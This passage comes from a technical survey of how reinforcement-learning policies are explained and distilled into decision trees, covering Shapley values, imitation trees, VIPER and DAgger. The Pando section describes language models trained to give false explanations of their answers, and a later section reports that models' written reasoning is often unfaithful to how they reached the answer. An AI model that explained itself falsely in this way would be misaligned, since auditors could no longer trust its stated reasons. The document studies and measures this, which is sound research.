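In *REASONX*, however, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) treat the rule on the path as the explanation of a tree's prediction, and note that most rule-based explanation methods do the same. The path accurately records what the program computed, since the vehicle did check sensors 1 to 9 before sensor 10. If it braked late because sensor 4 was slow to respond, an engineer could find sensor 4 on the path but not in the sufficient reason.

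A path can also be more informative than a sufficient reason when a test combines several features. State and colleagues describe a tree that predicts whether a cup of water is liquid from the room temperature and the warmth a heater adds. When the room is at −10 °C and the heater adds 20 degrees, the path gives the rule that water is liquid if the sum of the two is between 0 and 100. The sufficient reason consists of both values, −10 and 20, because neither guarantees the prediction alone. Someone who knows only the room temperature can use the rule to work out that the heater must add between 10 and 110 degrees, but cannot learn this from the sufficient reason.

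The path depends on how the tree happens to be arranged. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) studies trees that look different but give the same output for every input, and cites earlier work which found that such duplicates can make up a significant share of the near-optimal trees for a problem. If the vehicle's tree tested sensor 10 first, its behaviour would be identical, but the path for the same state would have one condition instead of ten. The set of sufficient reasons would not change. An engineer debugging the program therefore needs the path, but a sufficient reason is more useful to someone who wants to know which facts about the situation fixed the action.

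### The same questions for neural networks

Sufficient reasons are defined for any policy, including a neural network, but they are much harder to compute for networks. Barceló and colleagues compared models with only yes-or-no inputs and outputs. They call one class of models more interpretable than another for a given question if a computer can answer that question more easily for the first class. The table gives the worst-case difficulty.

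| Question | Decision tree | Network with a single unit | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these feature values guarantee the output? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Do any k or fewer of the feature values guarantee it? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing k or fewer features change it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs give "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

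"Polynomial" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. No one knows a polynomial method for any of the other entries, and most researchers believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are probably even harder than NP-complete ones.

The top row matters most here, because removing surplus conditions means repeatedly asking whether the remaining feature values guarantee the output. A tree has a list of leaves to check, but a network with hidden layers has no such list. Barceló and colleagues show that such a network can imitate any logical formula, so answering the question for a network can be as hard as checking whether a formula is true for all values of its variables.

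A single unit avoids this difficulty. The braking rule fits in one unit that adds up the sensors' reports and brakes if the total is at least 1. To find a shortest sufficient reason, a program ranks the features by how strongly they push towards the actual output and checks whether the top few are enough. A single unit is therefore easier to explain than a tree for this question but harder for counting inputs, so neither is simply more interpretable, even in this formal sense.

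Barceló and colleagues also proved that, under standard assumptions and with a limit on the precision of the weights, finding the smallest change to an input that alters the output is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6.

These results concern only the worst case, and Marques-Silva points out that modern solvers often handle problems that are intractable in theory. They also measure time relative to the size of the model, which favours trees when a tree has to be much larger than a network that does the same job. For example, converting a small network that computes the odd-number rule with 20 switches into a tree would save nothing. The fast procedure would have to search more than a million leaves, and a program could answer the same question by running the network on all 1,048,576 possible inputs.

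### What a sufficient reason leaves out

A sufficient reason identifies precisely what leads the policy to choose an action, but not the action's purpose. Its definition uses only the policy π, not the reward, the transition probabilities or the return. The report from sensor 10 guarantees that the vehicle brakes, but does not show that braking prevents a collision or explain why braking is better than swerving.

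Suppose a badly trained vehicle accelerates whenever any sensor reports an obstacle. If only sensor 10 reports one, the procedure gives the same sufficient reason as before, this time for accelerating. The explanation is correct and contains nothing unnecessary, but the action is disastrous. To recognise that, a person needs an explanation of what the vehicle is supposed to achieve and what will happen if it speeds up.

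## Explaining a policy that is too large to read

A sufficient reason explains only one action, and computing one for a large neural network may take too long. Researchers have therefore developed post-hoc explanations for policies that are too large to read. Some methods score how much each feature contributed to an action, some imitate the policy with a readable model, and some select episodes for people to watch. Others describe the policy's goals, the consequences of its actions and the alternatives.

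### Scores for the features behind an action

A feature score measures how much one feature of the state contributed to an action. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, treat the features as the team and the probability of the action as the winnings. Suppose the policy receives the features one at a time. Each new feature changes the probability by an amount that may depend on which features came before it. Its Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

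φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of features, the sum is over every set C of features without feature i, and v(C) is the probability of the action when the policy has only the features in C. The first bracket is the fraction of feature orderings in which exactly the features in C come before i.

In Beechey and colleagues' example, a car reaches a junction where a road sign shows a direction (right) and a distance (10 miles). The car turns right. Policy A follows the direction and ignores the distance, while policy B turns right if it has either piece of information. Each policy chooses at random when it has no information it can use.

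| Features available | Policy A turns right | Policy B turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under policy A, the direction raises the probability by 0.5 whether it comes first or second, so it scores 0.5 and the distance scores 0. Under policy B, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each scores (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25. In both cases the scores add up to 0.5, the total change from having no features to having both. The two policies get different scores even though their cars would look the same to someone watching them pass an intact sign.

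The middle rows of the table are assumptions, because a trained policy normally receives every feature and has no defined behaviour when some are missing. Beechey and colleagues define that behaviour by averaging the policy's action over the states it visits that match the known features. With this method, a feature that the policy never uses can still get a score if it is correlated with one that the policy does use. The main alternative treats features as independent, which gives unused features a score of 0 but also averages over combinations of feature values that cannot occur. The number of feature sets is also a difficulty, since HalfCheetah's 17 features have 131,072 subsets. In larger tasks, programs therefore estimate the scores from samples.

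Even exact scores can mislead. Suppose a vehicle brakes if its braking system is on and at least one of ten sensors reports an obstacle. The system is on, no sensor reports an obstacle, and the vehicle drives on. The only sufficient reason is that none of the ten sensors reports an obstacle. The switch is irrelevant because turning it off would not make the vehicle brake. But if the switch and each sensor are independently on half the time, the Shapley values for braking are about +0.41 for the switch and −0.09 for each sensor. The switch gets by far the largest score because having the system on makes braking more likely on average, which does not explain why the vehicle drove on.

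Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) make this objection in *Explainability is NOT a Game* with a small decision tree, where Shapley values rank a feature that belongs to no sufficient reason above features that do. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this can happen for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, and *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of exactly 0. A mechanic who wants to know what would change an action should therefore not rank its causes by Shapley value.

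Scores for single actions also leave the rest of the policy unexplained. In *From Explainability to Interpretability*, Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) argue that people cannot use such scores to predict or reproduce a policy's behaviour, even if the scores match their intuition. They used the scores to build a readable policy. For CartPole, they grouped states with similar scores, found the boundary between the groups and fitted a formula to it. The resulting policy, a single weighted sum of the four features, performed about as well as the original network.

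### A readable imitation of the policy

Li and colleagues' formula is a readable imitation of a complex policy. Methods for producing such imitations usually start from a record of states and the actions the policy took in them, and often produce a decision tree. Unlike a set of scores, an imitation gives an action for every state, so a person can use it to predict what the policy will do, though the prediction may be wrong.

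Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often small trees predicted an agent's next action. With only one leaf per available action, the trees were right 96.8% of the time in CartPole, 88.7% in MountainCar and 72.8% in LunarLander. Removing the size limit hardly helped, giving 97.1%, 86.8% and 72.9%. The trees learned from actions recorded while the agents were still training, so they may partly reflect behaviour that the agents later lost.

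Even the CartPole figure implies about 16 wrong predictions in a 500-step episode, and any that occur when the pole is close to falling could badly mislead someone who relies on the tree.

An imitation can also predict every action correctly while relying on different information than the policy does. If two sensors have always agreed, a tree that tests one of them will choose the same actions as a network that uses the other. Their actions will differ only when one sensor fails, which is probably when an engineer will consult the tree. Agreement on actions is therefore weaker than faithfulness, which requires an explanation to reflect what the policy computes.

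Most imitations of a policy reproduce only its choice of action. Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, point out that a tree that does this can't answer many questions about how well an agent performs or what will happen next. Each leaf of their tree also stores the expected return, the usual change in the state, and the probability of moving to each other leaf. A user can follow these probabilities to see where the agent is likely to go.

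A tree that imitates a policy may have to be larger, and so harder to read, if it predicts more than the policy's actions. Bewley and Lawry tested trees of up to 200 leaves on a simulated car that drives along a straight road with a wall at each end. Trees that gave equal weight to all three kinds of prediction eventually predicted actions almost as well as trees built only for that purpose, but they needed more leaves to do so. The gap was widest at around 50 to 100 leaves. The equally weighted trees remained noticeably worse at predicting the return than a tree built only to predict it.

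### Selected episodes

People can also learn about a policy by watching it, but most of what they see will be routine. HIGHLIGHTS, a method published by Amir and Amir in 2018, summarises an agent's behaviour. According to *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026), it finds important states in a record of that behaviour and extracts the states and actions around them. It judges importance from the agent's Q-values, so in CartPole it would favour moments when the pole is close to falling. Madumal and colleagues report that participants preferred these summaries to explanations of the full policy, but that their confidence did not always match their assessments of the agent.

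A summary of an agent's behaviour shows what the agent did but not the rule it followed, so viewers have to generalise from a few cases. The choice of cases may also mislead them. Someone who sees only narrow escapes could conclude that a generally safe policy is reckless. No selection can reveal a fault in states the agent did not reach.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people can work out an agent's goal from different types of explanation. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. Each of 100 participants answered four questions with each type of explanation, choosing among the four goals.

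| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting the features that most influenced the next action | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% |

Only the video clearly helped people do better than guessing overall. The reward descriptions helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to lose a life, since it was the only one with negative expected rewards. With the highlighted images, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. This is a poor result for feature scores, but the method was not based on Shapley values and was not designed to explain long-term goals, which the question was about.

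Participants could not tell which explanations were helping them. They rated their understanding almost equally for the video (3.56 out of 5) and the description of the next action (3.50), despite the large difference in accuracy. When they were "very confident" about an answer based on the next action, they were right only 20.8% of the time.

Rajapakse and colleagues use recorded behaviour to measure how much particular habits matter. In one of their tasks, a version of HalfCheetah, the robot has to balance speed against energy use, and long leaps are fast but use a lot of energy. They cut episodes into segments of 20 steps, group similar segments, and train a new policy with one group left out. If the new policy is slower but uses less energy, the missing behaviour probably favoured speed. If it gets worse at both, the cause may be poor training data. The measurements also come from smaller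 policies trained to imitate the original, so the method has the same weakness as other imitations.

### Goals, consequences and alternatives

The explanations so far mostly identify the features or past situations associated with an action. They leave out the action's purpose, which is often what people mean by "why". An explanation of the choice may not explain the outcome either. In Beechey and colleagues' road example, the left and right turns lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the sign explains why the car turned right but has no effect on how far it travels.

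In their earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Beechey and colleagues show that scoring the features behind the value function V explains only how V arrives at its prediction of the return. The scores do not explain the outcome, because they have no relation to how the agent behaves or performs.

Madumal and colleagues set out to connect actions to goals. They first asked 30 people to watch agents play the strategy game *StarCraft II* and explain in their own words what the agents were doing. In the 240 explanations, people most often mentioned actions and features of the game, followed by things the agent would do later. A typical explanation was that the agent wanted barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which one event enables a second, which causes a third. Madumal and colleagues call the later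 action the distal action.

Their method combines three components:

- A causal graph, drawn by hand, shows how each action changes the state and how those changes lead to rewards. For instance, training soldiers increases the size of the army, which makes it possible to destroy enemy units and buildings.
- A small decision tree imitates the agent's policy.
- A neural network predicts the distal action from the agent's recent states and actions.

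An earlier version used the causal graph without the tree. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that this version could show that an action was sensible but not why the agent chose it, so in Miller's terms it gave a justification. The tree is meant to supply the agent's own reasons. To explain an action, the program takes the tests along the path through the tree, keeps those whose features also lie on the causal chain from the action to a reward, and adds the reward. In one example, the path tests the numbers of soldiers and barracks, but the explanation includes only the soldiers and the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

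To answer a "why not" question, the program looks for a small change that would have led to the action the question asks about. Suppose the agent has three barracks, and the tree's path requires more than two. The program lowers the number to 1.99, just past the threshold, and checks whether the tree now chooses to build barracks. If it does, the explanation can contrast the actual number of barracks with the number that would have changed the decision.

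The explanation also includes the distal action, a later action that the current one enables. When the agent trains a soldier instead of building barracks, the explanation is that the army is below its best size of 18, that training a soldier will enable an attack, and that the goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings. No path through a decision tree gives the reader this combination of condition, next step and purpose.

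Madumal and colleagues tested these explanations on 90 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw three scenarios built with *StarCraft II*, one with distal explanations, one with the earlier causal explanations and one with no explanation, so 30 people saw each combination of scenario and explanation condition. The agent attacked an enemy base in the first scenario, rescued a missing unit in the second and had to build something with the participant in the third. Participants watched clips of the agent and could ask "why" and "why not" questions. They then saw four new clips and predicted the agent's next action or, in the joint task, chose the action that would best help it.

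| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Joint task | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations were significantly better than none in every scenario, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the joint task. In that task, 42% of participants gave distal explanations the top rating for understanding, compared with 19% for causal ones, while in the rescue scenario the ratings hardly differed. Distal explanations may have helped most in the joint task because a partner who knows what the agent plans to do next can prepare for it, but the experiment did not test this.

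These are some of the best results for any explanation of a large policy, but someone has to draw the causal graph, and Madumal and colleagues concede that this may be infeasible for larger problems. The filter can also hide faults. For Bastani and colleagues' cart-pole policy, a correct causal graph would justify omitting the cart's position from the explanation, even though that is what an engineer needs to see.

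*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends this kind of question to teams of agents. Its explanations, including those of why a task failed, helped people predict the team's behaviour better than a baseline method did. The paper attributes the improvement to showing which conditions were certain, which were not, and what the other agents were doing.

### Rudin's objection

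Cynthia Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. An explanation that cannot replace the model must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its readers generally do not know which. Madumal and colleagues' LunarLander tree, for example, mispredicted more than a quarter of the agent's actions. When the stakes are high, Rudin opposes relying on such explanations and recommends using a readable model from the start.

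This argument is strongest against imitations that stand in for the whole policy. It is weaker against partial explanations, which can be incomplete without being wrong. For example, a sufficient reason is a post-hoc explanation that is exactly right about the action it explains, yet it could not replace the policy because it covers only the states that share its feature values. Some uses also do not require accuracy in every case. An engineer looking for faults can use an imitation to generate hypotheses and test each one on the real policy, so a wrong hypothesis wastes some time. An injured pedestrian or a court may have no way to run the test.

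Another reply is that a readable model may not exist for the task. Li and colleagues note that simpler policies often perform worse, and some controllers still need hundreds of thousands of leaves after every attempt to shrink them. Then the alternative to an imperfect explanation may be a worse policy or no explanation. The explanation is still imperfect, so its users need to know how often, and preferably where, it fails.

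### Hidden decision trees in language models

Researchers can rarely check an explanation of a neural network directly, because nobody knows what rule the network follows. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training 720 small language models to follow decision trees that the researchers had chosen. Each model read a description with ten named fields, such as the horsepower and colour of a car, and answered yes or no. The trees had depths of 1 to 4, and a tree of depth d used exactly d of the ten fields.

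A third of the models also learned to explain their answers truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on fields that the real rule did not use, and the rest learned to give only answers. GPT-5.1 then tried to work out each rule from ten examples of the model's answers, with or without the output of one explanation method. A second AI system applied the proposed rule to 90 new cases. The table shows how often the result matched the model's answer.

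| Information in addition to the ten examples | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Gradients measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each part of the input, and relevance patching scores these parts in a more elaborate way. Circuit tracing is meant to follow the computation through the network. Asking models to explain themselves was the best method when their explanations were true, but it was worse than using the examples alone when they were false. When the explanations were false, relevance patching was the best of these methods. Circuit tracing and the other methods that examine the network's internal representations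 gave no reliable benefit in any setting.

The successful methods' scores depended on whether a field was part of the rule. For relevance patching, whether the field was part of the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in scores beyond what the field's name and value explained, compared with at most about 2% for the methods that did not help. Scores from some of the unhelpful methods mostly reflected which field was being scored, whether or not it affected the answer.

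Performance fell quickly as the trees grew. For models that gave no explanations, rules based on relevance patching predicted 96.6% of answers at depth 1, 90.4% at depth 2, 70.9% at depth 3 and 60.8% at depth 4. The last figure is hardly better than always giving the more common answer, which would be right 50 to 60% of the time. The method still identified many of the right fields at depth 4, but the system could not recover the thresholds and combinations. Part of the difficulty was a lack of examples, since a complete tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves and ten examples leave at least six unseen.

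Access to the network's internals also helped little beyond knowing what kind of rule to look for. A simple program assumed the rule was a decision tree and took a vote among the trees consistent with the ten examples. It scored 77.1% on models without explanations, 2.6 points below relevance patching. Zhong and colleagues worked with small models and artificial rules, and real policies may be harder to explain because their important features may not have names.

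### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this reasoning as an explanation of the answer, but it may be no more faithful than the false explanations in *Pando*. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) points out that it may include reasons that played no part in the answer, or omit something that did.

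Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step of a language model's written reasoning mattered in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They stopped the model after every step, let it finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first remark had no effect, but the second raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%. Nothing in the wording showed which remark mattered. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps from the text, did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score.

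The reasoning often made little difference to whether the model was right. When the smallest model in the study used its longer "thinking" mode, 61% of its responses had a chance of reaching the correct answer that was above 50% at every step, including the first. The written steps in those responses could still be sound mathematics, but they did not explain how the model found the answer.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed individual steps from the reasoning of 16 models to see whether the answer changed. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason, 74 to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but 24% on medical questions. *Lie to Me* (2026) also cites evidence that reasoning models are more faithful than others, and concludes that faithfulness depends on the combination of model and task.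 A good result for one model on mathematics is therefore weak evidence about another model, or about the same model on medicine.

*Position* (2026) recommends testing a piece of reasoning by changing the factor it presents as decisive. If a model gives low income as its reason for refusing a loan, an auditor can raise the income in the application and see whether the model approves it. If the model still refuses, the stated reason was at best incomplete. If it approves, income mattered, but the auditor still has to test for factors the model left out of its explanation.

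## Turning a neural network policy into a small tree

Researchers also train trees to imitate neural networks so that the trees can replace them. The aim is a tree that performs well and is small enough to read, so differences between the tree and the network matter only if they lower the return.

### Copying the teacher's record

The simplest form of distillation has three steps:

1. Run the teacher for many episodes and record each state with the action the teacher took.
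2. Fit a decision tree to most of the record, usually with CART, as if the actions were classes to predict.
3. Use the rest of the record to check how often the tree chooses the teacher's action.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) applies this to a team of agents that communicate with one another. Each agent's record has 100,000 states from 1,000 episodes, with 50 features per state. Each tree has about 1,800 tests at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20.

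A tree can do well in step 3 and still fail when it controls the machine, because the record contains only states that the teacher reached. A good CartPole teacher keeps the pole almost upright, so the tree learns from few examples of a pole leaning at 8 degrees. If the tree makes a small mistake and the pole leans that far, the tree will probably make another mistake.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain that if an imitation errs with probability p in the states the teacher visits, it may make as many as T²p mistakes in an episode of T steps. The first mistake can happen at any step and may lead to mistakes at every later step. With p = 0.001 and T = 500, the imitation could make up to 250 mistakes. The expected number would be 0.5 if its error rate stayed the same in the states it reaches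 itself.

### Letting the tree act

Ross and colleagues' solution, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects examples from the states that the imitation reaches. Applied to a tree, it works as follows:

1. Fit a first tree to the teacher's record.
2. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher which action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add these examples to the record, fit a new tree to the whole record, and go back to step 2.
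5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in a separate test.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with linear controllers instead of trees. In a kart-racing game, a person demonstrated how to steer around a track that floats in space. A controller that learned only from these demonstrations kept falling off. More demonstration laps did not help, because the laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. A controller trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

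In *Super Mario Bros.*, the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. Controllers trained to copy its recorded play often got stuck against obstacles, a position the teacher was never in. DAgger added that position to the training data, along with the actions the teacher would take to escape it.

DAgger needs a teacher that can provide an action for any state. Labeling states is tedious for a human driver, but a neural network can label thousands almost instantly, so DAgger is well suited to distillation.

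### Giving more weight to dangerous states

DAgger, as described so far, treats all mistakes alike. Ross and colleagues proved that its extra cost over an episode grows with uTp, where p is now the error rate in the states the imitation reaches and u is the most a single wrong action can add to the cost. If the teacher could quickly recover from any mistake, u is small. But a wrong push in CartPole can lose the reward for the rest of the episode, so u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than T²p.

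*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) shows that ranking policies by their number of mistakes can even favour the worse one. Its example is a corridor, described here with numbers that fit it. The agent starts in the middle. A side passage near the left end leads to a reward of 30, and the right end has a reward of 29.5. The teacher walks left and turns into the passage. A policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher at every step but one, but it misses the passage and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the teacher at almost every step and earns 29.5.

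Their algorithm, VIPER, follows DAgger's rounds but gives each recorded state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

V(s) is the teacher's expected return from state s, and min_a Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes the worst available action and the teacher then takes over. The weight is therefore the most expected return the agent can lose through one mistake in that state.

Suppose a CartPole teacher expects to keep the pole up for another 400 steps in both of these states:

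| State | V(s) | Q for the wrong push | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole upright and almost still | 400 | 399 | 1 |
| Pole at 11 degrees and falling | 400 | 1 | 399 |

A wrong push is almost harmless in the first state but disastrous in the second. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a new sample from the record, choosing each state with probability proportional to its weight. If the record holds 1,000 states of the first kind and 10 of the second, the dangerous states are 1% of the record but about 80% of the new sample. A tree with only a few leaves will then get the dangerous states right first.

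When there are more than two actions, the weight is only a rough measure of how much a mistake by the tree would matter. In LunarLander, a state gets a large weight if one of the four actions would cause a crash, even if the tree is likely to confuse only two of the safe ones. For teachers without Q-values, such as those trained with policy-gradient methods, Bastani and colleagues use the log of the probability the teacher gives each action. The weight then depends on how improbable the teacher's least likely action is, which may not match how much that action would reduce the return.

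### VIPER's original results

VIPER's main test, in 2018, was the Atari game Pong, with the positions and motion of the ball and paddle as the state. The teacher was a deep Q-network that achieved a perfect score of 21. The table gives the number of nodes in the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

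In a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games. A three-node tree, which makes a single test, was enough for a version of cart-pole in which the cart also had to move right. HalfCheetah needed a tree of 9,757 nodes, which scored 4,014 to the teacher's 4,189.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could verify. For the simplified Pong, a program searched for any starting position from which the 31-node tree would lose. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball, a fault that the 50 perfect games had not revealed. The researchers added a test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there, and the program then proved that the tree never loses.

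A tree must be much smaller for a person to understand it than for a computer to run it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER grows trees with many nodes and disregards interpretability.

### Why imitations grow large

CART fits a tree to the teacher's actions, so it keeps adding tests as long as they improve its predictions, whether or not they affect the return. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic allowed each tree up to 1,024 leaves. They report that the CartPole tree grew far larger than the task required simply because the limit allowed it. The tree for MountainCar stopped at 340 leaves, even with a limit of 2,048.

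Some of these tests do not change the action. If the teacher pushes left in 95% of the states on one side of a test and in 70% of those on the other, CART may keep the test because it separates the examples better, even though both leaves push left.

A teacher that samples its actions from a probability distribution also gives inconsistent examples. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) sampled three actions from a PPO teacher in every state, so the same state could appear in the record with different actions. A tree with 100 leaves matched the teacher's most likely action in 78.3% of test states, while a forest of 100 trees, with 190,628 nodes in total, matched it in only 63.3%. The paper suggests that the inconsistent examples were the likely reason the extra nodes did not improve the match.

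When a tree's size is strictly limited, imitation can also waste leaves on states that the tree never reaches. Vos and Verwer (2023) demonstrate this in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* with FrozenLake, a grid world where the agent has to cross a slippery board without falling into a hole. On a board of 12 by 12 squares, the best policy is too complicated for a tree with eight leaves. The teacher often crosses the right side of the board, so VIPER used some of the leaves to copy the teacher's moves there. The resulting tree never got that far, and it lacked the leaves to avoid holes on the left. It scored 0.19 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1. The best eight-leaf tree that Vos and Verwer found without imitation scored 0.68.

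So a good small policy may have to behave differently from the teacher, and more training does not change this. DAgger's guarantees assume that some tree of the permitted size can imitate the teacher well.

### Pruning by visits and return

Ringer and Tokic start with a large imitation and cut it down, using the return to decide which cuts to keep. They took trained networks for ten standard tasks, recorded their actions and fitted a tree to each record. Some of the trees lost a lot of performance before any pruning:

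| Task | Teacher's return | First tree's return |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 262 | 236 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The trees for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, another simulated walking robot, lost the most return. Ringer and Tokic think the limit of 1,024 leaves is probably the cause. VIPER's HalfCheetah tree supports this, since it had almost five times as many leaves and kept 96% of its teacher's return. But VIPER's teacher scored less than half as much as Ringer and Tokic's, and may have been easier to copy. In LunarLander, the tree did much better than its teacher. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better, but they did not test this.

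Their pruning method assumes that the nodes a policy visits least are usually the least important:

1. Run the tree and count the visits to each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes. For a tree with 1,024 leaves, the first batch has 32.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its average return.
4. If the return is at or above a floor, keep the cut. If not, restore the nodes, split the batch in half and try each half separately, down to single nodes if necessary.
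5. Wherever a test leads to two leaves with the same action, replace all three nodes with one leaf. This does not change the policy.
6. Count the visits again and repeat. When no candidates are left, retry the nodes that could not be removed earlier, and stop when every remaining cut fails.

The return has to be measured because a rarely visited node may be essential. A good CartPole policy seldom lets the pole reach 11 degrees, so the leaf that handles this state has few visits, but without it the pole may fall. VIPER gives such states more weight while it builds the tree. Ringer and Tokic's method works on the finished tree and rejects cuts that lower the return too much.

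The floor depends on the return of the last tree that passed, R_prev:

R_min = min(max(R_prev − Δ, Φ), Γ)

Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step, Φ is the lowest return that is ever acceptable, and Γ is the first tree's return minus Δ. Suppose the first tree averages 400, Δ is 20 and Φ is 320, so Γ is 380. If the last tree scored 390, the next must score at least 370. If it scored 330, the next must score at least 320. If it scored 450, perhaps by luck, the next needs only 380, because Γ caps the required score so that one high result doesn't make it too strict. The return can fall gradually over many cuts, but never below 320.

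In CartPole, the last cut reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without loss of performance. In most of the other tasks, the return declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply once the tree became too small. Pruning by visits and return did better in most tasks than limiting the depth or removing tests on groups of states where the teacher nearly always took the same action.

The results for LunarLanderContinuous, a version of LunarLander with adjustable engine power, were less regular:

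| Leaves | Average return | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70.4% |

The 32-leaf tree did better than the 126-leaf tree, so an engineer who stopped pruning when the return first fell would have missed it. But the spreads are very wide, and for the 116-leaf tree the spread is larger than the average. Part of the difference between the 32-leaf and 31-leaf trees may be luck. An engineer who picks the 32-leaf tree for its high score should test it again on new episodes before relying on it.

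Wide spreads also make the floor less reliable, since a harmful cut may pass in a lucky set of episodes. The test covers only situations that occur in those episodes. If the cart never starts near the end of the track, a branch for that situation will rarely be used, and removing it will seem harmless.

The method records every accepted cut and its effect on the return, so an engineer can trace how the final tree came about. Ringer and Tokic count this as an advantage over training a small tree from the start, but they measured interpretability only by the number of leaves and did not ask people to read the trees. CART also chose the original tree's first test for a tree with many more leaves, and the method cannot replace it with one that suits a small tree better, because cuts only remove tests.

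### Making each test an action

Other methods look for a small tree from the start. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* does this by changing the task so that applying a test is an action. In CartPole, for example, every feature is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the agent begins each decision knowing only that range. It can test whether the pole's angle is at most 0.5, and the answer halves the angle's range. It can then apply another test or push the cart, and after a push all the ranges return to 0–1.

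During training, a neural network chooses the tests and pushes, but its input includes only the ranges, not the features' actual values. Each set of ranges therefore corresponds to one node of a tree. To extract the tree, a program runs the network at the root, follows both possible results of the chosen test, and repeats this at each new node until every path ends in a push. The tree reproduces the network's policy exactly, so there is no need to train a tree to imitate the network.

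Each test carries a small penalty, so among trees that do the task equally well, the one with the shortest average path gets the most reward. A designer can also set a maximum depth by forbidding further tests after a certain number.

The paper's PotholeWorld task shows why it helps to impose the limit during training. A car drives on a three-lane road. The first lane gives 10% less reward but has no potholes, while the other two have potholes at fixed positions. A deep tree can store these positions and switch lanes to avoid the potholes. When the tree was too shallow for this, the method learned to stay in the first lane, whereas VIPER still trained its tree to imitate an expert that switched lanes, and the tree hit potholes.

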